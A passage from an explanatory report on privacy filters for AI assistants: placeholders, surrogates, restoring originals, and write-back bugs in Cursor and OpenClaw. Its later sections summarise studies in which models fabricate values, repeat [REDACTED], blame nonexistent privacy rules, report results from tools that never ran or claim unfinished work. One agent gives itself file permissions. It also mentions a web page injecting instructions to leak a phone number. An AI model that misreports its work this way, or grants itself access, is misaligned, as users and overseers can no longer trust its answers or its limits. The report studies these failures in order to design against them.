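The choice of detector affected accuracy more than the label did. When GPT-5.2 selected the values to replace, instead of the team's own detector, accuracy on Mem0 fell from 67.9% to 32.2%, even with typed placeholders. Differences in detection may also help explain why placeholders did much damage on RGB but little here. Deußer and colleagues' filter hid public facts along with private ones, while MemPrivacy's detector was designed to leave ordinary preferences and habits readable.

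Chen and colleagues didn't test surrogates, which carry an extra risk when an assistant saves them to memory. VTR erases its mapping table at the end of a session, but an assistant's memory can last for years. If the assistant saves Ellis's dose as the surrogate 5 mg and the filter then erases the table, later conversations will start from the wrong dose with no way to correct it. A saved [DOSE_1] would also be useless by then, but it would be recognizable as a placeholder.

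### Training on replaced text

Language models can also learn from replaced values during training. In *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* (2025), Landes, Chaise and colleagues compared training on redacted text with training on text containing surrogates. They used about two million hospital notes from MIMIC-III, in which tags such as [**Doctor Last Name**] stand for the removed details. They left the tags in one copy of the notes and replaced more than 11 million tags with surrogates in another.

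Software drew the fake names according to how common they were in the United States, and picked dates at random from 2010 to 2022 and ages from 1 to 110. It didn't shift each patient's dates together, so a record could show a patient leaving hospital before the date they arrived. For ambiguous tags, a clinical language model predicted a suitable word based on the rest of the sentence.

The researchers continued the training of four existing models on each copy, then taught all eight resulting models to find identifiers in a different set of medical records. The scores below combine the share of identifiers found with the share of detections that were correct, and give every type of identifier equal weight:

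| Model | Trained on redacted notes | Trained on surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa base | 97.7 | 97.5 |
| RoBERTa large | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| XLM-RoBERTa base | 96.9 | 97.2 |
| XLM-RoBERTa large | 97.7 | 98.0 |

Training on surrogates worked slightly better than training on redacted text for the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa models. Redacted text was slightly better for RoBERTa large, and the difference for RoBERTa base was not statistically significant. This surprised the researchers, who had expected surrogates to work better for every model. The test records contained realistic substitutes, which should have favoured the models trained on surrogates.

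The errors differed more than the scores. After training on surrogates, RoBERTa large more often mistook ordinary medical terms, including TSH (thyroid-stimulating hormone), for places. But it correctly treated "Gleason", a prostate cancer scoring system, as a medical term, while the version trained on redacted notes did not.

Landes and colleagues also used the RoBERTa large models to fill gaps in the original notes. After "Delivering OB: Dr.", the model trained on redacted text produced an asterisk, and the model trained on surrogates produced "Jones". For an admission date, the redaction model produced fragments of punctuation and digits, and the surrogate model produced 9 September 2011. These are selected examples without an error rate, but they show that a model can reproduce the kind of replacement in its training text. A reader would notice an asterisk in a generated note but could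 easily accept Dr Jones as the patient's doctor.

Other studies suggest that the effect of training on replaced text depends on the task. Deußer and colleagues' literature review cites a Swedish clinical model that performed almost as well when trained on pseudonymised text as on the original, and a study of five clinical language tasks in which the losses varied. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data* (2023) found that text classification results were similar across replacement methods, but summaries got worse when a language model had edited the training texts more heavily. A classifier can often recognise an article's subject without the right names, whereas a summary has to reproduce them.

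Builders of general training data have also used substitutes, but often fixed ones. Hugging Face replaced email addresses in FineWeb, a large collection of web text, with standard example addresses, and replaced public IP addresses with a few that weren't responding to network tests at the time. For StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, the developers replaced names, emails, keys and passwords in the training data with visible tags, but replaced IP addresses with a handful of fake private ones.

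If a filter replaces IP addresses with the same few fake ones, those addresses may appear in thousands of unrelated contexts in a model's training data, and the model may learn to produce them when a program needs an address. Anyone who knows the fake addresses can search for them in the model's output, and a developer can block them. This doesn't work for fake names in hospital notes, because thousands of real doctors have the same names, such as Jones.

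## Restoring the originals, and what happens when that fails

Margaret Ellis wants the letter to her clinic to carry her own name. The filter on her computer can put it back because the mapping table never left the computer. The round trip goes like this:

1. The filter replaces "Margaret Ellis" with [PERSON_1], or with a surrogate such as Joan Whitaker, and stores the pair in the table.
2. It sends the changed prompt to the remote model.
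3. The model writes a letter containing the replacement and sends it back.
4. The filter searches the letter for every replacement it has issued and looks each one up.
5. It inserts the originals and shows Ellis the finished letter.

A filter can reverse some replacements without a table of the originals. VTR decrypts fake numbers with the session key and restores dates by undoing the shift, as Elmahallawy and colleagues describe. Undoing the shift also works for dates the model has calculated. Suppose the filter gives the model 5 August 2017 as the date of Ellis's follow-up, and the model has to find the date two weeks later. It answers 19 August 2017, and the filter adds back 3,328 days to get the correct date, 29 September 2026. If the filter had encrypted each date separately, decrypting 19 August would produce an unrelated date.

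Restoring the original values depends on the model copying each replacement exactly. Hall's *Your Coding Agent Doesn't Need Your Secrets* describes a program that sits between a coding agent and the remote model and adds an instruction to every prompt to reproduce the placeholders unchanged. Without that instruction, Hall writes, a model may treat a placeholder as junk or as a blank to fill in. Restoration can also fail because a model's answer is usually streamed in pieces. If one piece ends with "[PER" and the next begins with "SON_1]", a filter that searches each piece separately finds nothing to restore.

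### Placeholders that the model changes, drops or invents

*Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) measured how often restoration fails. The test used synthetic contracts, certificates, business letters, personnel documents and hospital discharge summaries, 190 in UK English and 190 in Russian. Software replaced the personal details with placeholders such as [PERSON_1]. Two small models, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B, each wrote a summary of every document and a reply to it, giving 760 answers per language. The target was to restore at least 99% of the placeholders in the answers.

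Beskorovainyi also wrote the software under test, pii-roundtrip, and would consider selling a version of it if at least five potential users asked. To limit the room for favourable choices, Beskorovainyi published the documents and scoring rules before the final test and committed to reporting the result whatever it was.

In UK English, the software met the target and restored all 65 placeholders that the models had altered. The scoring program counted one failure in error.

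The software did well because it tolerates small changes, such as a missing bracket or an extra word inside the brackets. A stricter program would miss [PATIENT_PERSON_1], and Ellis's letter would go out signed with it. In earlier rounds, Beskorovainyi tested pii-guard, a Russian tool whose placeholders are longer tags with several attributes. Its own parser failed to restore 128 of the 130 tags that the models had altered. In one answer, Gemma left the closing slash off 29 tags, and the parser restored none of them. A more tolerant parser, which needed only the type and number from each tag, restored them all. The 130 altered tags came from ten answers, so a user would see many fully restored letters before one full of tags.

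Models can also leave placeholders out. When given pii-guard's own instructions, Qwen used no placeholders in 25 of 40 answers, either describing the details in words or omitting them. The tool still scored 99.8% for restoration in that test, because the score covers only placeholders that appear in the answers.

Placeholders that a model invents have no originals to restore. Qwen wrote 85 of them in its Russian answers and 21 in its English ones, while Gemma wrote none. Most of the saved examples are [ORG_2] in a reply to a certificate, where the model had to name an organisation that the document hadn't mentioned. In a similar example from Deußer and colleagues, a model correctly answered "United Kingdom" to a question that mentioned Europe. After the filter replaced Europe with <LOC>-4, the model answered <COUNTRY NAME>, a placeholder the filter had never issued.

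If Ellis's letter begins "Dear [PERSON_2]", she can see that a name is missing and type it in. A model that has seen only surrogates is more likely to invent a doctor's name in the same style, such as "Dr Patel", and Ellis cannot tell by looking whether the model invented the name or the filter restored it.

### Names with the wrong ending

In English, a filter can usually insert a name in the form it stored. Russian names change their endings according to their role in the sentence, so a letter from Kharitonov and a letter to him need different forms. The model writes [PERSON_1] in both places, so the filter has to work out the right ending.

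This is where Beskorovainyi's software failed. It correctly restored 94.6% of the name placeholders in Qwen's Russian answers and 94.7% in Gemma's, and about a quarter of the answers contained at least one wrong name. All 288 recorded failures in Russian involved names. Beskorovainyi checked them by hand:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A component borrowed from pii-guard chose the wrong form | 188 | Kharitony, a plural, for Kharitonov |
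| The mapping table contained a wrong name | 82 | Timofya for Timofey |
| The software's own handling of unfamiliar first names failed | 11 | |
| The scoring program rejected a correct name | 7 | |

The measured restoration rate depends on the scoring program. The final version gives 98.9% for all Russian placeholders. Two earlier versions, which accepted the plural as a form of the surname, would have given 99.8–99.9% on the same answers.

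Even the final version doesn't check whether each name returned to the right place. An early version of the software gave people with the same surname the same placeholder, so the restored answer could, for example, name the landlord instead of the tenant. Beskorovainyi considers this kind of error worse than a leak because the user is unlikely to notice it. The software may also do worse on real documents, since Beskorovainyi developed it on text from the same generator as the test text. Larger models may handle placeholders differently.

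English surrogates have a similar problem to the one with endings. A model that reads about Joan Whitaker may write "Ms Whitaker" or "Joan". If the table contains only the full name, the filter won't find either form, and the fake name stays in Ellis's letter. The filter could also store the parts of each name, but a shorter string is more likely to match something else in the answer.

### Surrogates that match the wrong words

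Suppose the filter has changed Ellis's daily dose from 3 mg to 5 mg, and she asks which warfarin tablets she can combine to reach her dose. The model replies that British pharmacies supply tablets of 0.5, 1, 3 and 5 mg. When the filter restores the originals, it finds "5 mg" in its table and changes it to "3 mg", so the answer now lists 3 mg twice and omits 5 mg. If the answer gives a unit after every number, a crude search also finds "5 mg" inside "0.5 mg" and changes it to "0.3 mg", a strength that pharmacies don't supply.

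Matching only complete numbers with their units prevents the second mistake but not the first, because the 5 mg in the list is identical to the surrogate. Some names cause the same problem. If the filter had replaced "Margaret" with "June", restoring the name could change an appointment on 8 June to one on 8 Margaret. A placeholder such as [DOSE_1] avoids this because it doesn't occur in ordinary medical advice.

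Calculated values, like the 140 tablets in the earlier example, have no entry in the table, so the filter can't restore them. If Ellis asks her age in August 2026, the model works from the fake birth date and answers 74. The filter restores the birth date wherever the model repeats it, so she may read that she was born on 14 March 1961 and is 74 years old, when she is actually 65. Shifting today's date along with the other dates prevents this mistake.

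### Checks before restoring

A tolerant filter repairs more mistakes, but it may also insert a private value where it doesn't belong. *PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter filter. Its placeholders contain only an identifier, such as [P1], and the type of each value stays on the user's computer.

When an answer comes back, the filter restores an original only if the placeholder's identifier is in its table and the placeholder is consistent with the private metadata stored in that entry. It leaves altered or invented placeholders in the text, even if they closely resemble valid ones. The filter would leave [PATIENT_P1] in Ellis's letter for her to correct, whereas Beskorovainyi's software tries to repair such forms.

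Gu and colleagues want to prevent fabricated placeholders from releasing private data. The lookup alone can't do this when identifiers are as simple as [P1]. If a model summarises a web page where somebody has typed [P1], that string matches a real entry. The metadata check can then reject it, but only if something about the placeholder contradicts what the filter has stored.

Neither check would help much with surrogates. The "5 mg" in the list of tablets would pass both, because it has an entry in the table and, as a dose of warfarin, is the right type.

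### Cursor's agents save [REDACTED] over working code

In the cases described so far, a failed restoration spoils an answer but leaves the original intact on the user's computer. An agent that edits files can destroy the original. It reads the file through the filter, changes something and saves its version. If no software restores the real values before the save, the placeholders or surrogates overwrite them. This is called write-back.

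This happened to users of Cursor, a coding tool whose cloud agents edit code on remote machines. In *Cursor Cloud is redacting environment variable values found in code*, a thread on the company's forum, a user reported that the agents had begun changing lines unrelated to their tasks. They were writing [REDACTED] over any value that matched one of the user's environment variables, which are settings that a program reads from the system it runs on. The user suspected a scanner that checked whole files before saving them.

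A reply from Cursor gave a different explanation. When a user marks a secret as "Redacted", Cursor removes its value from everything the model sees, including the contents of files. The model therefore reads [REDACTED] where the code has a real value, and may write that placeholder back into the file. Cursor asked whether the user had marked ordinary settings this way, such as AWS_DEFAULT_REGION, which sets the Amazon data centre region to use. The user confirmed that the variable in question was marked and didn't need to be.

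Cursor suggested marking only real secrets, such as passwords and API keys, until it could fix the problem. It also agreed that agents shouldn't overwrite existing code even when the value is a real secret. A later reply read, "This should be fixed now!", with no explanation of how.

Cursor's documentation on secrets in commits, the saved sets of changes to a codebase, has also changed. An earlier page, *Security & Network*, described rejecting any commit that contained a redacted secret. The current page, *Secrets & Network*, describes replacing the secret with [REDACTED] in commits, as well as in the agent's tool results and transcript. Replacement keeps the secret out of the saved code, but it can break a program that needs the value there, and it doesn't force somebody to look at the commit as a rejection does. The page now recommends ordinary environment variables, which the agent can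 see, for settings that aren't sensitive.

### OpenClaw restores the value when the user saves

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. The program behind its settings page used to send passwords and API keys in full to any software that connected to it. A code change titled *security: redact credentials from config.get gateway responses* hides them. If a setting's name contains "token", "password", "secret" or "API key", the program replaces its value with `__OPENCLAW_REDACTED__`, a fixed string of the kind programmers call a sentinel.

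When the user saves the page, OpenClaw compares each sensitive setting with the copy on disk:

| What the saved page contains | What OpenClaw writes to the file |
|---|---|
| The sentinel, and the file has a value for that setting | The value from the file |
| A new password typed by the user | The new password |
| The sentinel, but the file has no such setting | Nothing; it rejects the save and asks for an explicit value |

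OpenClaw can replace every secret with the same string because it finds each original by its position in the file, without a separate mapping table. But the code in this change matches list entries by number, so if a user deletes the first of two accounts in a list, the second moves into first place and receives the deleted account's password. Accounts stored under their own names don't have this problem.

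The filter also hid too much. It replaced `maxTokens`, a limit on the length of a model's output, because "token" can mean a login credential as well as a small piece of text that a language model processes. `maxTokens` must be a number, so the settings failed validation when they came back containing the sentinel. This error revealed the mistake. If the filter had replaced the limit of 65,536 with another plausible number, the settings would have passed validation. OpenClaw's *fix(config): avoid redacting maxTokens-like fields* stopped the filter from matching such names.

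### The same code change with a surrogate

Suppose a coding agent has to correct a spelling mistake in a file that also names the region where a company stores its data. With visible redaction, a reviewer would see this change:

```diff
- region = "us-east-1"
+ region = "[REDACTED]"
```

No region has that name, so the reviewer will probably reject the change, and if not, the program will fail when it tries to connect. With an unmarked surrogate, the change might look like this:

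```diff
- region = "us-east-1"
+ region = "eu-west-2"
```

Both are real Amazon regions, the first in Virginia and the second in London, so the change looks like a deliberate move. The program may run normally while it stores new customer files in another country. A careful reviewer could still ask why a spelling correction changed the region. But if the agent copies the setting into a new file, the reviewer has no old line to compare it with and no reason to ask.

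Restoring the original on saving, as OpenClaw does, doesn't work reliably with surrogates. Nobody would choose `__OPENCLAW_REDACTED__` as a password, so when that value is saved, it's safe to assume that the user left the setting alone. But suppose a filter has replaced Ellis's 3 mg dose with a surrogate of 5 mg, and her doctor then raises the dose to 5 mg and asks an agent to update her record. When the agent saves 5 mg, the filter changes it back to 3 mg, because it can't distinguish a copied surrogate from a new value that happens to be the same.

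### Restoring in the answer or at the tool call

Chat filters restore the originals in the final answer, just before the user reads it. For an agent this is often too late, because it acts by calling tools along the way. Suppose an assistant that sees Ellis's surrogates has to do four jobs for her:

| Job | Originals restored only in the final answer | Originals restored at each tool call |
|---|---|---|
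| Text a reminder to her phone | The text goes to 0117 496 0385 | The text goes to 0113 496 0142 |
| Find her hospital record | It finds nobody, or a real Joan Whitaker | It finds Margaret Ellis |
| Correct a spelling mistake in her notes | It saves 5 mg over her real dose | It saves her real dose of 3 mg |
| Order 1 mg warfarin tablets for 28 days | It orders 140 | It orders 140 if the model has done the multiplication |

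In the first job, late restoration also hides the mistake. The agent reports that it has sent a text to the fake number, 0117 496 0385, but the filter changes this to her real number before she reads the report, so she can't see that the text went to the wrong number. If the filter had used the placeholder [PHONE_1] instead, the texting service would have rejected it, and she would know that no reminder had gone out.

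Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes restoring original values when an agent calls a tool. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools.) In the example, an agent copies customers' contact details from a spreadsheet into a sales database. If the agent looks at the rows, it sees [EMAIL_1], [PHONE_1] and [NAME_1]. When it passes these placeholders to the database tool, the software running the agent replaces them with the originals, so the real details reach the database without passing through the model.

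Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection*, measured how this kind of restoration affects an agent's accuracy. Their agent answered questions about hospital records by writing a small query program, using similar past queries as examples. These examples contained patient numbers and other private values, which the filter replaced with references such as h7. The remote model could then use h7 in a query, and software on the local machine would insert the real value before running it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the remote model, the agent answered 4.83% of the questions correctly without restoration and 84.17% with it.

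Restoration can't make up for a filter that hides too much. When the filter replaced whole fields instead of just the private values within them, the same agent answered only 52.33% correctly, even with restoration on. Another model, MiniMax-M2.5, answered 6.17% correctly, compared with 76.83% when the filter replaced only the private values. Replacing whole fields had removed the structure of the example queries, which the model needed to write its own.

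A tool's reply can also contain the private value. If the agent looks up Ellis's appointment, the clinic's system may return her full name, which then goes to the remote model, so the filter has to process each reply too. *SlotGuard* (2026), which describes a similar filter for coding agents, gives the example of a password appearing in a tool's ordinary output. In a second test by Li and colleagues, with records from a simulated online shop, masking without this step exposed a protected value to MiniMax in 22.67% of trials. Processing the replies reduced this to 0.67% when the filter replaced whole fields, but only to 12% when it replaced just the parts it classified as private, although this narrower filter had given much better answers about hospital records.

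Filtering the replies makes it harder for the agent to check its own work. Suppose it fills in a form with [PHONE_1] and reads the field back. If restoration worked, the form contains the real number, which the filter turns back into [PHONE_1]. If it failed, the form contains the text "[PHONE_1]". The agent sees [PHONE_1] in both cases, so anyone checking whether restoration worked must look at the form itself or at a log kept on the local machine.

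Restoring at the tool call also means that the model's choice of tool determines where the real value goes. A malicious web page could instruct an agent to send [PHONE_1] to a stranger, and the software would insert Ellis's number. Anthropic suggests fixed rules about where each kind of data may go. For example, the software could insert her number only into messages to her clinic.

OpenClaw restores its credentials for language-model services even later. According to its *Secrets runtime model*, most of the program handles a sentinel instead of the real API key, and OpenClaw swaps in the key immediately before sending a request. Unlike the fixed string on the settings page, each of these sentinels contains encrypted data that the program can authenticate. If it finds a sentinel it doesn't recognise, it blocks the request. Software for some services has to receive the real key slightly earlier.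 The real key also remains in memory, so the documentation warns that sentinels don't replace proper isolation.

Tool calls can also solve the problem of calculated values, if the tool does the calculation. For the tablet order, the model could write a program that multiplies DOSE_1 by 28. The local software would replace DOSE_1 with 3 and run the program, which would return 84. This is harder with a surrogate, because the model would probably write 5 × 28, and the filter would have to work out that this 5 is Ellis's dose and not, for example, the number of tablets in a strip.

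## What agents do when a value is visibly redacted

A person reviewing a code change will probably notice [REDACTED], but agents often read redacted values with nobody watching. Suppose Margaret Ellis asks an assistant for her daily warfarin dose, and the hospital's system replies:

```json
{"status": "ok", "daily_warfarin_mg": "[REDACTED]"}
```

The assistant should tell her that the system withheld the dose. It might instead answer "Your dose is [REDACTED]", make up a figure such as 4 mg, or say that it can't open medical records, although it has just opened hers.

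### Replies that report success but contain no answer

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, measured how often a model gives such answers. They wrote 1,024 requests for exact values held in fictional company systems, such as a bank balance or a blood-test result, with eight requests for each combination of 16 kinds of system and eight kinds of failure. The software forced the model to call a tool on its first turn and allowed more calls on the next two. Every call returned the same unusable reply, so retrying couldn't help.

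A second model then gave each response one of four labels:

| Label | What it would look like for Ellis's dose |
|---|---|
| Honest report | "The system withheld the dose, so I can't tell you what it is" |
| Unfaithful refusal | "I'm not able to look up medical records" |
| Hedged answer | "The dose seems to be 4 mg, but this may be wrong" |
| Fabrication | "Your dose is 4 mg", or "Your dose is [REDACTED]" |

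Fabrications and unfaithful refusals both count as dishonest:

dishonest rate = (fabrications + unfaithful refusals) / all responses

The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash with two prompts. The "deployment" prompt told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, and the neutral prompt left this instruction out. The results cover 688 of the requests, 86 for each kind of failure. They leave out the other 336 because those asked for something the tool didn't offer, so a refusal could have been truthful.

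| What the tool returned | Dishonest, neutral prompt | Dishonest, deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Success, with [REDACTED] as the value | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Success, with garbled text as the value | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Success, with an outdated or unavailable value | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Success, without the field that held the answer | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Success, with no data | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Success, cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
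| Server error | 1.2% | 0% |
| Timeout | 1.2% | 0% |

Sethi and colleagues call a failure signalled if the status in the tool's reply indicates it, and unsignalled if the status still indicates success. Under the deployment prompt, none of the 172 responses to signalled failures was dishonest. When the tool reported success but returned [REDACTED], 39 of 86 responses were dishonest.

The 45.3% rate covers responses that repeated the unusable text as well as those that invented a value. The paper labels both as fabrications, which made up 96 of the 97 dishonest responses under the deployment prompt across all failures, and it doesn't count repeats separately. Repeats may be a large part of the total, because the rate was much lower when the reply contained no data to repeat. "Your dose is [REDACTED]" is a useless answer, but it won't lead Ellis to take the wrong number of tablets. A repeated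 tag does more damage when an agent saves it over the real value, as Cursor's agents did.

Software for building agents doesn't prevent the problem by default. Sethi and colleagues read the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none included instructions for handling a tool failure. In a slightly different version of the test, which used the prompt from one of these frameworks, CrewAI, 24.67% of responses across all the failures were dishonest.

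### Making the model declare whether retrieval worked

The remedy is an instruction added to the end of the prompt. It requires the model to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. The model must choose FAILED if the tool returned nothing usable, and the instruction lists a redacted placeholder as one example. Sethi and colleagues describe the instruction as a single sentence, but it runs to several lines.

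| Change to the deployment prompt | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| None | 14.10% |
| Added an instruction to check the tool's reply | 6.54% |
| Replaced the instruction to rely on the tool with one to check its reply | 4.51% |
| Added the status declaration | 0.87% |

The declaration reduced dishonest responses from 97 to 6. Sethi and colleagues think it worked best because it gave the model an approved alternative to answering, whereas the other two instructions only told it to check. The declaration also names most of the failures in the test, which may explain part of the improvement.

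Software can also check the declaration and stop the answer before it reaches Ellis if the line says FAILED or is missing. Over 99% of responses that declared FAILED were honest, while 46–49% of those that left the line out were fabrications. Some responses, however, declared FAILED and then gave a false reason.

The test can't show how often the model would declare FAILED after receiving a usable value. Every reply in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always declared FAILED would get a perfect score. A hospital that wanted to use the declaration would have to measure these false alarms itself.

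Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models may behave differently. Three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two sizes of the open model gpt-oss, also fabricated more under the deployment prompt than under the neutral one, by 6 to 17 percentage points. An instruction to check the reply helped all three, although one of the improvements could have been due to chance. The status declaration was tested only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it also worked with prompts from three frameworks. With CrewAI's prompt, it cut the dishonest rate from 28.29% to 6.09% on systems set aside for the final test.

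Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the same family, assigned the labels, and one person checked a sample of 30. That person agreed with 94.4% of the labels on requests within the tool's scope. The check also showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had wrongly labelled truthful refusals as unfaithful when the tool didn't offer the requested information, so the main results exclude those requests.

### Privacy instructions and false refusals

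Unfaithful refusals, in which a model blames a restriction that doesn't exist, were rare in one set of tests but became more common when the prompt stressed privacy. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models tool replies that reported success but contained empty, missing or malformed data. With a neutral prompt, one of 396 responses blamed a nonexistent privacy rule or other restriction. When the prompt also said to put user privacy and data security first, 15 of 380 did, and nine of those involved the tool for fetching medical records.

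Fabrication was far more common in this study, at 56.6% with the neutral prompt, but Singh defined it broadly. If a model received an empty reply and told the user that no profile existed, Singh counted this as fabrication because the model had treated a fault as a real result.

If Ellis's assistant receives [REDACTED] and tells her that a privacy rule blocked the dose, it is guessing. The guess may be right if a sanitizer removed the value, but the tag alone doesn't show whether the cause was a filter, a permission setting or a fault in the hospital's software.

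### Errors and partial data in longer tasks

Signalling a failure works less well when an agent has several steps to complete. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks on a real file system with real databases and a local web server. Each task needed two to seven tool calls. The software introduced nine kinds of fault, such as a locked database, a file the agent had no permission to read, or a query that returned only some of its rows, and every fault had a workaround.

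In 17.3% of the 2,100 runs, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate ranged across models from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. It was highest, at 38.3%, when the tool returned partial data that looked complete. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

To find out whether the content of the reply made the difference, Kaynar and colleagues repeated the same calls and changed only what came back:

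| Reply | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Statement that the data were unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

An explicit denial more than halved the fabrications here, whereas it eliminated them in the Gemini test. One reason may be that any wrong answer stated as fact counted as fabrication, including an ordinary mistake made after finding another source. Weaker agents would make more of these mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated in 33% of runs with a denial and 37% with partial data, while DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 0% with a denial and 25% with partial data.

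The partial-data result applies to sanitizers that delete whole records. If a hospital's filter drops the records of every patient who has opted out of research and returns the rest with a status of "ok", an agent asked how many patients take warfarin will count the rows it received and report too few.

An instruction never to make up values lowered the fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%. The agents mostly hadn't noticed that anything was missing. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, they repeated the faulty call at most once.

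### Results from tools that never ran

Some agents report a tool's result without running the tool. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) checked the logs of 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In one set of runs, the share of answers that described a result when no tool had returned anything ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model.

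The surrounding software explains 462 of the 469 runs in which the commercial models called no tool. It let a model write a tool request and a final answer in the same output, and if it found a final answer, it ended the session without running the tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software and 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface. Rewording the reply can't fix the problem, because the model never receives the reply. The software has to check that the call took place before it accepts the answer.

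### Newer models

Recent models still leave gaps in their work unreported. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of runs the agent didn't open every file, and in about four-fifths of those runs it didn't tell the user, so roughly half of all reviews had an undisclosed gap even though no tool had failed. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its earlier models to imagine inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task, but less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

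Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, came closer to testing a withheld value. They removed the passages that answered certain questions from a searchable copy of Wikipedia, then had the search tool report that it had found nothing reliable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rarely responded that they didn't know, doing so for 1.4% of questions when the tool returned irrelevant passages and 3.2% when it reported finding nothing. Ignoring the message often led to a correct answer, since the models answered 39% of the questions correctly from memory.

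A model can't remember Ellis's dose, so these two models might be more cautious about private records. But if a filter removed a public fact, such as the usual dose of a drug, filling it in from memory could be harmful, because the user wouldn't know that the answer came from the model's memory rather than the hospital's database.

The older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 paid more attention to the message, and its wording made a large difference:

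| What the search tool returned | Haiku answered "unknown" or similar |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | 28.2% |
| Irrelevant passages, with a low-confidence warning | 29.4% |
| An empty list | 48.5% |
| A bare code, NULL_RESULT | 49.7% |
| The code and an explanation | 57.3% |
| The code, an explanation and advice to search again or answer "unknown" | 80.7% |

The percentages are averages over two sets of questions. [REDACTED] resembles the bare code, which worked much worse than the version with an explanation and advice.

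### Reporting the withholding in the status field

A sanitizer can put these results to use by reporting the withheld value in the status as well as in the value itself. For Ellis's dose, it could send:

```json
{
  "status": "error",
  "reason": "withheld_by_privacy_filter",
  "message": "The record contains a dose, but a privacy filter withheld it. Retrying will not help. Tell the user that the dose is unavailable here.",
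  "daily_warfarin_mg": "[REDACTED]"
}
```

The tag is still useful because another program may copy the dose into a table and discard the status. The stated reason keeps the assistant from guessing and the hospital's engineers from looking for a broken server.

Sethi and colleagues propose converting unsignalled failures into signalled ones before they reach the model, but they haven't tested this proposal. The signalled failures they studied were server errors and timeouts, so we can only predict the effect of combining an error status with [REDACTED]. Each of their requests was also for a single value. If a filter withholds one field out of ten, marking the whole reply as an error could make an agent discard the other nine. A separate status for each field would avoid this.

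An agent may also try to get around a denial. Kaynar and colleagues normally stopped agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this restriction for the tasks with unreadable files, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, because it could give itself access. That was a correct solution in their test, but an agent that did the same to a privacy filter would expose the data, so the hospital has to keep the original out of the agent's reach, however the message is worded.

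### A surrogate leaves no failure to report

If the filter had inserted a surrogate, the reply would have been:

```json
{"status": "ok", "daily_warfarin_mg": 5}
```

A model that had to declare its retrieval status would write OK, because nothing would indicate a problem. Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor that checks whether the values in an agent's answer appear in the tools' output. It reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%, but it would accept the 5 mg because that value is in the output.

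Models often accept a plausible wrong answer from a tool even when they know the right one. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by planting wrong answers in web-search results. On average, the models repeated 68.0% of the plausible answers, such as the name of a former German chancellor instead of the current one. They repeated 36.9% of invented names and implausible figures, and 12.6% of irrelevant answers. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated about half of the plausible ones. Sanitizers choose surrogates to be plausible, and no model knows Ellis's real dose, so a model would find the 5 mg harder to reject than any of these planted answers.

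Agents also rarely recover when a fake value gets into a tool call. Gurram's software intercepted each model's first tool call before it ran and changed one detail to a wrong but valid one, such as a different city or patient number. When the altered call ran without errors, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The agents could have noticed that the reply was about the wrong city, but they rarely repeated the call. An agent that has seen only the fake name "Joan Whitaker" wouldn't have that clue, because it expects a reply about Joan Whitaker.

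*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) reports that agents given persistently misleading tool results can do worse than they do with no results. A warning beside the value may not be enough to prevent this. Yang and colleagues found that labelling search results as unreliable reduced but did not eliminate the wrong answers that models repeated, and that a low-confidence warning hardly affected Haiku while it could still read the passages.

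## Conventions for marking a withheld or replaced value

An agent could probably understand a reason such as `withheld_by_privacy_filter` in the reply about Margaret Ellis's dose, but an ordinary database program recognises only the codes that its developers planned for. Several fields have agreed on codes for values that somebody has hidden or changed. A good mark has to meet five requirements:

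| Requirement | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Software can read it | The manual explains that the doses are fake, but the prescribing program never reads the manual |
| It never equals a real value | A driver whose licence plate reads NULL gets other people's fines |
| It fits the field's type | A date column rejects [REDACTED] and the import stops |
| It shows whether the filter removed, generalised or replaced the value | An analyst throws away "1961", which is true, or keeps 2 February 1952, which is false |
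| It reveals nothing about the original | Eight asterisks, a space and five more show the length of "Margaret Ellis" |

Marks can be in-band, which means inside the value itself, or out-of-band, which means beside it in a flag, status field or metadata record. An in-band mark m works only if

m ∈ dom(a) and m ∉ R

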